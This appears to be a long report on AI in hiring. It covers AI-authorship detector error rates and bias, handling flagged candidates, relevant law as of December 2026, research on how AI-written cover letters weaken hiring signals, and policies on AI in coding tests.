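An employer can test its AI interview by having staff with different levels of skill take it twice, once unaided and once reading out a model's answers, with half starting each way. If weak staff score as well as strong ones when a model helps them, the employer can't safely rely on the interview alone. The employer can also question a random sample of the applicants who pass, in person and on the same topics, so that the check includes people who raised no suspicion.

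## What to do when a candidate's work is flagged

A detector's flag, an odd typing log or an unconvincing interview can lead an employer to suspect a candidate of using AI. The weight that suspicion deserves depends on the method's error rates and on how many candidates use AI.

### How often a flag is right

Xu and colleagues reported that their method, on average, caught 48.4% of AI-involved work and wrongly flagged 1% of human work. Suppose an employer runs 1,000 coding submissions through a detector with those rates. If models helped with 200 of the submissions, the detector catches about 97 of them and misses 103, and it wrongly flags 8 of the 800 human submissions. If models helped with only 20, it catches about 10, misses the other 10, and wrongly flags about 10 human submissions.

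| Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | Missed cases | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97 | 8 | 103 | 92% |
| 10% | 48 | 9 | 52 | 84% |
| 2% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% |

The number of false flags hardly changes, because most submissions are honest in every row, while the number of correct flags falls by nine-tenths.

The total number of flags is a clue to the base rate. This detector would flag about 105 submissions in the first row, 20 in the last, and 10 if nobody had used a model. An employer who gets 10 flags from 1,000 submissions therefore has little reason to believe any of them.

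The same method caught just 11% of files in which a model only filled gaps in a person's own code. At that detection rate, 74% of flags would be correct if 20% of candidates used models this way, and 19% would be correct if 2% did.

### Odds and second opinions

The same calculation works as a multiplication, which makes it easier to add further evidence:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (true-positive rate / false-positive rate)

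The odds are the chance that a model was involved divided by the chance that it wasn't. The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*, here 48.4. At a base rate of 20%, the odds start at 20/80, or 0.25, and rise to about 12 to 1. At 2%, they start at 2/98 and rise to about 1 to 1.

The absence of a flag doesn't clear a candidate. Its likelihood ratio is 51.6/99, or about 0.52, which lowers a 20% chance of model involvement only to about 12%.

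The starting odds should be based on the candidates the employer runs through the detector. In the earlier example, 10% of candidates used a model, but they took a third of the places on the shortlist. Running the detector only on that shortlist would raise the share of flags that are correct from 84% to 96% and would test fewer honest candidates.

An employer can multiply the odds again for a second piece of evidence only if the errors in the two pieces of evidence are independent. If a second detector has the same error rates as the first and errs independently of it, two flags have a combined likelihood ratio of 48.4 squared, or about 2,340. Even at a base rate of 2%, a suspicion based on both flags is then right 98% of the time.

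Now suppose both detectors tend to flag tidy, heavily commented code. The second flags 90% of the AI files that the first caught, but also 60% of the human files that the first wrongly flagged. Its flag multiplies the odds that a file is AI-generated by only 90/60, or 1.5, so the suspicion is right 60% of the time. If the second detector always agreed with the first, its flag would add no information.

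It is unclear how much real detectors' results overlap. *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 prose detectors and found that only 5.5% of pairs had scores with a correlation above 0.6. This is weak reassurance, because six of the 16 were worse than guessing at separating AI essays from human ones, and detectors can disagree simply because they are inaccurate. For code, AICD Bench found human programs that every detector in its tests labelled as AI.

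An employer that uses two detectors can test both on answers written before ChatGPT was released. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of answers and their errors are independent, both should flag the same answer about once in 10,000. If both flag the same five answers in 1,000, they tend to make the same mistakes.

### One applicant, fifty applications

Even a 1% false-positive rate adds up for applicants, who may go through the same kind of screening dozens of times, though each employer screens them only once. If errors are independent, someone screened 50 times has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of at least one false flag.

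A detector's errors on one person's applications probably aren't independent, because people reuse cover letters and keep the same habits in code. If 1,000 honest applicants each apply to 50 employers, a 1% false positive rate produces about 500 false flags. If the errors are independent, about 395 people get at least one flag and about 14 get three or more. But at the same average error rate, all 500 flags could fall on 20 people whose writing triggers the detector half the time. If employers rejected every flagged application, those 20 would each lose about 25 applications and the other 980 people would lose none.

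*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) predicted that employers who share software would be more likely to reject the same people. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) later found some of this overlap in 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics screened between 2018 and 2022. Of the applicants who applied to ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would predict. Applicants would have needed to submit 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. But in an older experiment with 83,000 applications to large US firms, rejections by different employers looked independent.

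The pymetrics software scored online games, not authorship, and it rejected about 42% of applications, so its numbers don't apply to detectors. But if many employers buy the same detector and act on its flags, the same mistake can follow an applicant from one employer to the next. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that shared algorithms are less of a problem than people suppose and that the usual objections fail. Even so, an applicant can't do much about a repeated mistake, particularly if nobody tells them about the flag.

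### Whose work detectors wrongly flag

The best-known evidence that detectors wrongly flag some groups more than others is now mostly of historical interest. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on human-written essays from the TOEFL English exam and from American eighth-graders. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the TOEFL essays and almost none of the American ones, as recounted in Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). The likely cause was low perplexity, meaning that the wording was predictable, as it tends to be when writers have a smaller vocabulary. False positives fell when the researchers had ChatGPT make the TOEFL essays' vocabulary sound more native, and rose when they had it simplify the American essays.

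There were only 179 essays, and the two groups also differed in age and task. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, responded that its product had a significant gap only on texts under 300 words. This should do little to reassure employers, because most answers on application forms are shorter than that.

Stowe and colleagues used a far larger collection, 41,743 essays by American school students, including 10,664 by students still learning English. Most of the 16 detectors were more likely to flag the learners' essays, but the difference was substantial for only four, most of them poor detectors. Desklib, the best of the 16 with an AUROC of 0.994, showed almost no gap between learners and other students. Most detectors flagged poorer students' essays less often.

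In Smirnov's *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026), a public detector set to a 1% false-positive rate flagged 56% of formal essays by native speakers. Smirnov argues that detectors mainly measure how typical a text is, which leads them to flag polished human prose but also lets them recognise text from unfamiliar models. If so, removing the false flags would also remove the ability to catch new models. Smirnov tried many remedies, including combining detectors, and none worked.

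That is a strong result about public detectors, but it probably doesn't hold for the best commercial ones. Pangram and GPTZero did well in Epoch AI's test even though accomplished writers wrote the human passages.

Applicants can't reliably avoid false flags by having someone correct their English. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 open detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, before and after professional human editing. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false-positive rate from 25% to 32% but lowered that of MAGE, a trained detector, from 17% to 8%. The choice of detector mattered much more than the editing. Binoculars flagged almost none of the unedited manuscripts, while a simple measure based on word ranks flagged all of them.

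Much of the evidence on current commercial detectors comes from the companies that sell them. GPTZero reports that its version 5.0 flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays from the 2023 study. This clearly improves on the detectors of that time, but the essays have been public for years, so any developer could have tuned a product on them. The sample is also small enough that the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 3%.

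Detector results are also worth checking for groups other than non-native speakers. *BAID* (2025) reports uneven results for dialect and informal English. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian text, criticises researchers for explaining uneven results only by who the writer is, and argues that writing conditions also matter. If so, a detector could treat an answer typed under time pressure differently from one the same applicant polished at home.

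An average false-positive rate can hide such differences. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of honest applicants in one group and 5.5% in another, and the first group has nine times as many honest applicants, the average is still 1%. If the detector also catches 48.4% of AI-generated work, and 2% of applicants in each group submit such work, a flag is correct 66% of the time in the larger group but only 15% of the time in the smaller one.

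### The recruiters who say they rejected real people

Cawley's *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'* (November 2026) reported that 90% of recruiters "admit they turned away real candidates they thought were AI". The figure comes from a survey by the recruitment software company Greenhouse. Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026) describes what appears to be the full sample, 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries. Kitson's *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* (2026) gives a figure of 89% for the 500 respondents in the UK and Ireland.

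Kitson is more careful than Cawley's headline, saying only that these employers "believe" they turned away real candidates because the applications seemed fake or AI-generated. Most of them could hardly know, since employers rarely learn more about people they rejected at the first stage. The statement also mixes invented applicants with real people who used a model, and a real person's letter can be AI-generated. As in the surveys of suspected cheating, an employer could answer yes because of a single case.

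Greenhouse sells AI interviews, and its executives used the survey to argue for giving every applicant one. The result is decent evidence that recruiters reject people on suspicion and then doubt their own judgement. It doesn't show what share of honest applicants are rejected, and it isn't evidence about detectors, since an application can "seem" AI-generated to a recruiter who has never used a detector.

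### What each mistake costs

The simplest policy is to reject everyone the detector flags. For an employer who considers rejecting an honest candidate ten times as bad as missing a case, this makes sense only if the odds that a flag is right are better than 10 to 1. When 20% of submissions are AI-generated, the odds are about 12 to 1, so this employer would just about accept the policy, but one who considers a wrongful rejection 20 times as bad would not. When 2% are AI-generated, the odds are about even, and the policy makes sense only for an employer who thinks missing a case is the worse mistake.

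Employers will tend to underestimate the harm a false accusation does, because most of it falls on the candidate, who loses the job and may also acquire a record of dishonesty. The employer loses one applicant out of many and usually never learns that the accusation was false.

Missed cases harm other people, since a candidate who benefits from using a model can take an honest candidate's place. But rejecting candidates because they were flagged does little to prevent this when the detector misses 103 cases out of 200. A candidate the detector misses is also assessed again at the next interview, whereas a rejection is normally final.

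Checking takes relatively little time. A 15-minute conversation with every flagged candidate would take about 26 hours at the 20% base rate and five hours at 2%. It would take much less if the employer talked only to those whose scores would otherwise get them through. Very few employers have to decide so quickly that they must skip this step.

### Handling a flag

How an employer should handle a flag depends first on what it told the candidate before the test. If the instructions didn't restrict AI, a flag isn't evidence of misconduct. If they banned "AI tools" without mentioning grammar checkers or code completion, the candidate may have broken the rule unknowingly, and the employer should give them the benefit of the doubt. The employer should also state in the instructions that it uses a detector and explain what happens after a flag.

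A flag should lead only to a closer look by a person. It should not lower the score, move the application to the bottom of the pile or go into the notes that later interviewers read. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites research in which an "AI" label affected readers' judgements more than the text did. A reviewer who knows about the flag will find the work robotic, and the employer will count the same evidence twice. It is better to have someone who doesn't know about the flag score the work first, and to include a few unflagged candidates in the follow-up conversations without telling the interviewer who was flagged.

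The reviewer also needs evidence besides the detector's score. A plagiarism checker can show the source of a copied passage, but an AI detector gives only a verdict and a number, which neither the reviewer nor the candidate can check.

| Further evidence | What it adds |
|---|---|
| A second detector | Little, unless tests on human work show that it makes different mistakes |
| A large paste in the typing log | A good reason to ask where the text came from, which may be the candidate's own files |
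| A long match with a stored model solution | A lot in a project of hundreds of lines, very little in a 30-line answer |
| The candidate can't explain or change the code | Strong evidence about skill, weaker evidence about authorship |
| The candidate says they used a model | Settles that a model was involved, but not how much it did or whether the rules allowed it |
| Polished or formulaic style | Almost nothing, because the detector probably reacted to the same thing |

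As an invented example, suppose large pastes appear in 40% of AI-involved submissions and 4% of honest ones, and are otherwise unrelated to the detector's mistakes. A large paste then multiplies the odds of AI involvement by ten. If 2% of submissions involve AI and a flag alone is right half the time, a flag plus a large paste would be right about 91% of the time. That would justify a serious conversation, but about one in 11 of these candidates would be honest.

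Before any decision, the employer should tell the candidate which piece of work is in question and what the evidence is, and give them a few days to respond. Drafts, version histories and earlier work can help, but many honest people keep none of these, so not having them shouldn't count against anyone. Asking about the work itself, as in an ordinary technical interview, is usually more productive than asking "Did you use AI?" A candidate who needs another format because of a disability should get it. Someone other than the person who raised the suspicion should make the final decision.

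If the candidate understands the work but the employer still doubts that they wrote it, the employer can continue the hiring process. A supervised exercise will show more about the candidate's skill than further argument over who wrote the first one. If the candidate doesn't understand the work, the employer can reject them for that reason without accusing them of anything.

The employer should keep the submission, the instructions the candidate saw, the detector's name, version, threshold and score, the candidate's reply, and the reviewer's reasons. Vendors replace their models, so a later version may give a different score. The employer can also use these records to count how many flags reviewers uphold and check whether some groups receive more flags. If reviewers uphold 95% of flags, the detector may be excellent, or the reviewers may be accepting whatever it produces. The follow-up conversations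 with unflagged candidates help the employer tell which is happening.

### The law in December 2026

Much of the law depends on whether software makes a decision or informs a person who makes it. A system that automatically rejects every flagged applicant makes the decision, while one that prompts a recruiter to talk to the applicant informs it. If a recruiter confirms every flag without looking at the work, the employer shouldn't expect that to count as a human decision.

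In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that significantly affect someone and are based solely on automated processing. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. Such decisions are allowed in some cases, such as with the applicant's explicit consent, but the applicant can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor's authorship score if employers nearly always follow it.

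The UK has loosened its version. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed employers to automate most significant decisions if they tell the person, let them respond and contest the outcome, and provide human review on request. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information, remain more restricted.

The EU's AI Act classifies software for filtering applications or evaluating candidates as high-risk. The Digital Omnibus amendments postponed the resulting duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Employers will then have to assign trained people to oversee these systems, keep the logs for at least six months and tell candidates that the systems are being used. A detector built into a hiring platform probably counts as high-risk. The status of a general detector that a recruiter buys separately is less clear, because the classification depends on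 what the provider intended the system for. The Act also exempts some systems that don't materially influence a decision, but never those that profile people.

One employment rule in the Act has applied since February 2025. It bans AI that infers emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, and the European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment. Proctoring software that claims to detect cheating from a candidate's nervous expression is therefore risky legally as well as scientifically.

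The United States has no federal statute specifically about AI detectors in hiring, but ordinary discrimination law covers the results of using them. Bommasani and colleagues explain the usual test, the *four-fifths rule*. Regulators may investigate when one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's and the difference is statistically significant. The rule is a poor test of a detector because it can miss large differences in false accusations. If software wrongly rejects 1% of one group and 5.5% of another, 99% and 94.5% get through. That is a ratio of 0.95, which passes easily even though the second group is falsely accused more than five times as often. The federal guidelines do allow smaller differences to count in some cases.

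Employers also have to apply the adverse impact test to each job separately. The pymetrics software passed overall, but Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data. An April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give adverse impact cases low priority, though rejected applicants can still sue. The Americans with Disabilities Act also requires reasonable accommodations in hiring tests.

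State and city rules are more specific. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions and has prohibited uses that have a discriminatory effect. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, cover software that helps a person decide as well as software that decides alone, so they still apply when a recruiter makes the final decision to reject someone. They also require employers to keep the related records for four years.

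New York City's Local Law 144 is narrower, applying only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. Employers who use such a tool must have had an independent bias audit within the past year, publish a summary of it, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The law would plausibly cover a detector that rejects people automatically, but probably not one that only prompts a conversation. The required audit compares results by sex and by race or ethnicity, so it wouldn't directly reveal a higher error rate for people writing in a second language.

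## What written applications still tell an employer

Even an employer who never accuses anyone of using a model has to decide how much a good letter should count. Recruiters often can't tell whether a model wrote it, so the answer depends on whether better candidates still send better letters. Four studies have measured this, all with models from 2023 or 2024.

### Why good letters came from good candidates

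In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained how an action can reveal how good a candidate is, even if the action itself is no use to an employer. This works when the action is easier for good candidates than for weak ones.

Suppose a better chance of an interview is worth an hour of an applicant's time. A strong applicant can write a letter tailored to the job in 30 minutes, because they understand the advert and have relevant work to mention. A weak applicant would need two hours, so they send a generic letter instead. The employer can then pick out the strong applicants by their tailored letters. If a model cuts the time to five minutes for everyone, both kinds of applicant send tailored letters and the employer can no longer tell them apart this way. This happens because the weak applicant's time falls below an hour. If the model cut the strong applicant's time to five minutes but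 the weak applicant's only to 90, weak applicants would still send generic letters, and the employer could tell them apart as well as before.

On Freelancer.com, people around the world bid for short remote jobs. Galdin and Silbert (2025) found in *Making Talk Cheap* that, before ChatGPT, workers applying for coding jobs there spent only about a minute and a half on average reading the advert and writing a proposal. Even so, the workers who sent more tailored proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers had little other information when choosing quickly. Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* quotes Galdin as saying that employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes.

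### How AI can lower or raise accuracy

Suppose an employer scores letters out of 100, and experts' letters average 20 points more than other people's. Scores within each group have a standard deviation of 10. If the employer compares one expert's letter with one non-expert's, the difference in scores averages 20 points, with a standard deviation of 10 × √2, or about 14. If scores follow a bell curve, the expert's letter scores higher 92% of the time.

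AI can change both the gap and the noise:

| What AI does | Gap | Noise | Correct rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly improves weak letters | 20 → 10 | 10 → 10 | 92% → 76% |
| Narrows the gap but removes a lot of noise | 20 → 12 | 20 → 8 | 76% → 86% |

The second row could describe applicants whose clumsy English hides what they know. Here too, AI helps non-experts more than experts, but the employer still makes fewer mistakes because the letters are much easier to judge.

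Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, give a more general model of how AI can raise or lower accuracy. In slightly simplified notation, the quality of a letter is

s = a + e + G·b + ε

Here a is the applicant's effort, e is their expertise, b is the boost they get from AI, and ε is noise. G is 1 if AI is available and 0 if it isn't. The employer sees only the quality of the letter, s, and uses it to estimate e. If ρ is the correlation between e and s, the employer's average squared error is (1 − ρ²) times the variance of e.

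Whether AI helps the employer depends mainly on the covariance between e and b, which is positive if experts tend to get the bigger boost. Cowgill and colleagues illustrate this with a variance of 2 for the boost and 1 for expertise and noise. Those values give the following errors:

| Who gets the bigger boost | Covariance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because there is no AI | | 0.50 |
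| Non-experts | −0.5 | 0.92 |
| Neither group | 0 | 0.75 |
| Experts, by a modest amount | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Experts, by a lot | 1 | 0.33 |

So AI can make an employer less accurate even when it helps experts somewhat more than non-experts. The boost also depends on things unrelated to expertise, such as practice with chatbots, and the employer can't separate those from what the applicant knows. In this example, accuracy improves only once the covariance exceeds about 0.62. In theory, accuracy could also improve if AI helped non-experts so much more that employers could identify experts by their poor letters, but Cowgill and colleagues consider that unlikely.

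Their model holds the noise fixed, so it leaves out the second kind of change in the first table, though there is some evidence that this change happens. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) cites research in which older writing software, which didn't generate text, led to more hiring by making résumés clearer. But the paper's own theoretical result is that as applicants' ability to manipulate their applications becomes more varied, no selection rule, however complicated, can keep getting useful information from what they submit.

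### An experiment with known experts

Cowgill and colleagues tested their model in spring and summer 2023 with 343 writers recruited on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Half wrote letters applying for jobs in data science and management consulting, and the others pitched start-ups in retail and education. Each writer had experience in only one of their two assigned fields but wrote for both, first alone and then with the option of using ChatGPT. The 801 evaluators had hired or invested in the relevant field. They knew which letters and pitches came from writers who could use ChatGPT, and estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert.

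Cowgill and colleagues summarise the result as a 4–9% loss of accuracy. The 4% is a well-established rise in evaluators' uncertainty, and the 9% is the rise in their squared errors on a logarithmic scale. On the ordinary scale, the average squared error rose only from 0.304 to 0.307, which could easily be due to chance.

The published counts show why these measures differ. With ChatGPT, the share of judgements confidently right fell from 22% to 19%, but the share confidently wrong also fell, from 17% to 16%. A logarithmic scale gives a lot of weight to the loss of nearly perfect judgements. The evaluators clearly became less sure of themselves, but the evidence that they made worse mistakes overall is weaker.

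The evaluators also had little accuracy to lose. Someone who answered "50%" every time would have had an average squared error of 0.25, which is lower than the evaluators' error with or without ChatGPT. They gave experts slightly higher estimates than non-experts, but were far too confident.

ChatGPT made the letters more alike. Evaluators rated them about 4% higher, and the ratings varied about 9% less. On average, evaluators still put the chance that a writer was an expert at 45%, so they allowed for ChatGPT's help overall but found it harder to tell individual writers apart. They were also willing to pay 6–9% more for other evidence, such as a background check.

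ChatGPT made evaluators more accurate when they judged writers from countries where English isn't a main language, such as Poland and South Korea. On the logarithmic scale, it lowered evaluators' squared errors by about 16% for this group and raised them by about 19% for writers from English-speaking countries. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that experts with limited English still knew the technical terms of their field and could use them to direct ChatGPT, while non-experts could not. Experts in this group did change their pitches more after getting ChatGPT. However, the improvement depends on a single measure of accuracy, since evaluators' uncertainty did not differ significantly between the groups.

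### Tailored letters on Freelancer.com

Evaluators in the experiment knew which applicants had access to ChatGPT, but real employers rarely do. Two studies of Freelancer.com looked at what employers did without that information. In April 2023, the platform gave members on certain paid plans a button that generated a proposal from the job advert and the worker's profile. Employers couldn't see who had used it.

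Galdin and Silbert studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score how well each proposal fitted its advert, with extra weight on evidence that the worker had understood the task. Proposals nearly identical to another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring. They then calculated what price cut would help a worker as much as a proposal one standard deviation better. They did the same for reputation, the platform's score for a worker's past jobs and reviews.

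| One standard deviation better | Before ChatGPT | March–July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |

Employers had good reason to give the proposals less weight. Before ChatGPT, a hired worker whose proposal scored one standard deviation higher was about 5 percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. By 2024 that link had disappeared. The time a worker spent on the application still predicted a good result, but employers can't see how long a worker spent.

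Proposals' scores varied more in 2024 than before ChatGPT, partly because not everyone used AI, so the usual explanation that letters lose their value by becoming alike does not fit here. Proposals written with the platform's AI button averaged 11.9 out of 18, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Employers could still see which proposals were better tailored, but better tailoring no longer indicated who would do the better job.

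Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million applications for jobs in internet marketing and the programming language PHP from January to September 2023, the months around the launch of the button. They measured tailoring by how many important words a letter shared with the advert. Access to the button made workers' letters more tailored, especially if their earlier letters had been generic. It may also have raised their chance of a callback (a private message from the employer) by about 5%, but that result did not hold up under further checks.

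Across the market, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, with a drop of 70% for letters written with the button and 36% for the rest. ChatGPT may have written some of the rest, but workers who still tailored their own letters probably got less credit for it too. Employers who had hired on the platform shortly before the launch discounted tailoring more than those who hadn't.

At the same time, the link between a worker's reputation and callbacks grew 22% stronger. Employers seem to have used work histories to decide whom to contact, though reputation's weight in the final choice did not detectably change.

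The 52% figure compares the same market before and after the launch, so the button may not explain all of the change. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier, and ChatGPT was available throughout. Soon after ChatGPT's release, employers in Galdin and Silbert's data began to value tailoring less, and the drop continued after April 2023.

Letters may still contain some useful information, even when a model writes the first draft. Workers sent more than three-quarters of the letters they generated with the button within a minute. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer on a letter, their chance of winning the job was 0.29 percentage points higher, a large difference when only 0.44% of these applications succeeded. Cui and colleagues warn that editing may not be the cause, since people probably spend more time on jobs that suit them. If so, a carefully edited letter would still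 be useful to an employer who could recognise one, because it would suggest that the worker suits the job.

### Simulated and observed effects on hiring

Galdin and Silbert also estimated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from proposals. They built a model of the pre-ChatGPT market in which more able workers find it easier to write good proposals, and then removed the proposals. Employers in the simulation could then judge workers only by price and visible traits such as reputation and country. They hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

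Two features of the market caused most of this. More able workers tended to need higher pay, so they lost out when employers relied more on price. Employers could also learn little about ability from workers' visible traits, which explained only about 3% of its variation.

The real market seems much calmer:

| | Simulation | Observed by Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Value of written applications | None | Lower, but not gone at the callback stage |
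| Share of jobs filled | 1.5% lower | No detected change |
| Pay | 5% lower | No detected change |
| Who gets the jobs | Fewer of the ablest workers, more of the least able | Not measured |

These results conflict less than they appear to. The share of jobs filled can stay the same while different people fill them, because an employer who can no longer identify the best applicant will usually still hire someone. Even the simulation predicts only a small drop in hiring.

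The simulation shows the effect of losing proposals altogether, but employers in 2024 still gave a better proposal more than half its old value, and they relied more on reputation. Cui and colleagues followed the market for only about five months after the launch, and over a longer period AI could weaken other evidence that employers use.

Galdin and Silbert had no separate test of workers' skill, so they inferred ability from the effort workers put into their applications and the prices they asked. The low figure of 3% therefore means that reputation was a poor guide to the kind of ability that proposals revealed. Reputation did predict which hired workers would finish with five stars, both before and after ChatGPT, so employers had reason to rely on it.

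Cui and colleagues also found that the share of jobs completed stayed stable, which is some evidence against a sharp fall in the quality of the people hired. But completion is a crude measure, since a mediocre website still counts as finished. The 19% and 14% are best treated as estimates of what this market could lose if applications became worthless and nothing else changed, not as measurements of what has happened to hiring since ChatGPT.

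### Letters for graduate jobs

Freelance proposals are short, and the platform shows employers a worker's record. Graduates applying for a first permanent job have much less of a record, so a cover letter might matter more. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues tested this in spring 2024 with 137 students at two Dutch universities. The students had about an hour to write a cover letter to one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC. Half had access to ChatGPT 3.5 and a short lesson in using it. Two recruiters from the chosen company graded each letter without knowing that the experiment had two groups.

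Access to ChatGPT improved the letters by 0.22 standard deviations on average, although the evidence for this was fairly weak. The worst letters improved most, which makes it harder to tell applicants apart. Letters written with ChatGPT had 37% fewer grammatical errors but used longer words and were harder to read.

The students with ChatGPT had no detectable advantage in getting an interview. Abbas Nejad and colleagues attribute this to ChatGPT mainly improving the introductions and endings, while recruiters cared most about clarity and the applicant's reasons for wanting the job. That is plausible, but the experiment was too small to confirm it. The results are compatible with ChatGPT doing anything from lowering the odds of a better interview rating by about a quarter to more than doubling them. They also don't rule out a useful improvement in the section on motivation.

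In a second experiment, 401 recruiters each graded five of these letters. Some recruiters knew which letters students had written with ChatGPT, while others knew only that some of the letters had been written that way. The recruiters who knew which letters these were didn't mark them down. They gave better grades to strong letters that they knew a student had written alone, and were more likely to want to interview the writer. This suggests that recruiters still value good writing when they can be sure whose it is. However, the experiment used only two strong letters of each kind, so the result may depend on those letters.

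Abbas Nejad and colleagues used the results in a model of a labour market where the best candidates normally go to the best firms. They estimated that letters distorted by AI could reduce the market's total output by up to 0.8%. This figure is also simulated, and it depends on firms having to judge candidates mainly by their letters.

### What newer models may have changed

The newest data in these studies are from July 2024, and the Dutch students used a free model that was already dated. The finding that ChatGPT couldn't improve the section on motivation is the most likely to be out of date, because a current model can write from an applicant's CV, past letters, notes and answers to its questions. The advantage for experts with limited English may also have shrunk, because current models take much less skill to instruct and work well in many more languages.

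The effects of wider use are harder to predict. Only about 17% of the letters in the study by Cui and colleagues came from the platform's button. If nearly all applicants now use similar models, differences in access will matter less, and the remaining differences between letters may depend more on what applicants have done. But if some applicants use these tools much more skilfully than others, their letters will improve by different amounts, which will add noise, as in the model of Cowgill and colleagues.

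If an employer uses AI to score letters, the scores may partly depend on which chatbot the applicant used. When Abbas Nejad and colleagues had ChatGPT grade the students' letters, it gave higher marks to those it had helped to write, although it wasn't told which those were. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports a similar bias regardless of the candidate's quality.

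An employer can test whether applicants' letters still predict how well they do at the next stage. It could invite a random sample of applicants regardless of their letters, have someone who doesn't know the results score the letters, and compare those scores with how the applicants did. The sample has to include people with poor letters, because otherwise the employer only learns about differences among good ones. The employer would need about 200 applicants in the sample to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, which would be weak but useful.

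### Who loses when employers rely on reputation

Reputation now matters more for getting hired, which most obviously hurts newcomers, who need a job to build one. By Galdin and Silbert's figures, a worker whose reputation was one standard deviation below a rival's had to ask for about $28 less before ChatGPT to have the same chance of being hired. By 2024 the gap was $46, or about 43% of the average winning price. A proposal one standard deviation better than the rival's made up for nearly all of that disadvantage before ChatGPT, but only a third of it in 2024.

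The share of applications from workers who had never won a job on the platform also rose, from 13% before ChatGPT to 21% afterwards. Cui and colleagues suggest that the shift to work histories may favour established workers, but their figures on jobs filled can't show whether it has.

Distrust of letters may not be the only reason employers came to rely more on reputation. The average coding job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, and the platform lists applicants largely by reputation. An employer with too many applications to read may start at the top of the list. Galdin and Silbert tried to allow for this by counting only applications that employers had probably looked at, and the weight employers gave to reputation still rose sharply.

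Outside freelance platforms, the nearest equivalents to a reputation score are well-known former employers, prestigious universities and personal recommendations. Some applicants may have none of these, such as people applying for their first job and capable programmers who are self-taught or have just moved to a new country. In the past they could at least stand out by writing an unusually good letter.

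Cowgill and colleagues also warn that employers who lose one source of information may fall back on assumptions about applicants' demographic groups. They cite research on US "ban the box" laws, which stopped employers from asking about criminal records early in hiring. Some employers then relied more on characteristics such as race. None of the four studies tested whether the decline of the cover letter has had the same effect, but an employer can look for it by comparing the backgrounds of the people it shortlists before and after it stops giving weight to letters.

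## Forbidding, allowing or testing the use of AI

Employers can't make cover letters informative again, but they set the rules for their own coding tests. They can forbid AI and supervise candidates, allow AI and score only the result, or score how well candidates use AI.

| Policy | What the score measures | What the policy needs | Who loses out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | What the candidate can do unaided | A supervised room and the employer's own computers | People who work badly when watched or can't easily travel |
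| AI allowed, only the result scored | What the candidate and a model produce together | The same model for everyone | People without a good paid model, if the employer doesn't supply one |
| Use of AI scored | How well the candidate directs and checks a model | A supplied model, a full record and some supervision | People with little experience of AI, or of the supplied tool |

### Supervised tests without AI

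The best argument for a ban is that engineers have to notice when a model's code is wrong, and someone who can't program probably won't. One interviewer in the survey by Mahmoud and colleagues forbids AI for this reason, arguing that "people without these skills cannot develop good software just using GenAI tools".

Without effective supervision, a ban on AI mostly hurts honest candidates, who lose places on the shortlist to people who ignore it. A video call isn't enough, because candidates can use an AI tool during it. To enforce the ban, the employer has to bring candidates to a supervised room, which is hard on people who live far away, care for someone or have a disability that makes travel difficult.

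Romaniuk notes that the stress of being watched can also lower scores in live coding. An employer can probably reduce this effect by letting candidates work quietly on a locked-down computer and asking them to explain their work afterwards.

The main objection to banning AI is that the test then leaves out a growing part of the job. *Hunger beats tenure* (Rieseberg, 2026) describes how an Anthropic hiring manager stopped using traditional coding interviews in October 2026. Small coding challenges had been a weak but useful predictor of success on Rieseberg's teams. Claude is now better at them than people are, and the most effective engineers succeed regardless of how good they are at such tests.

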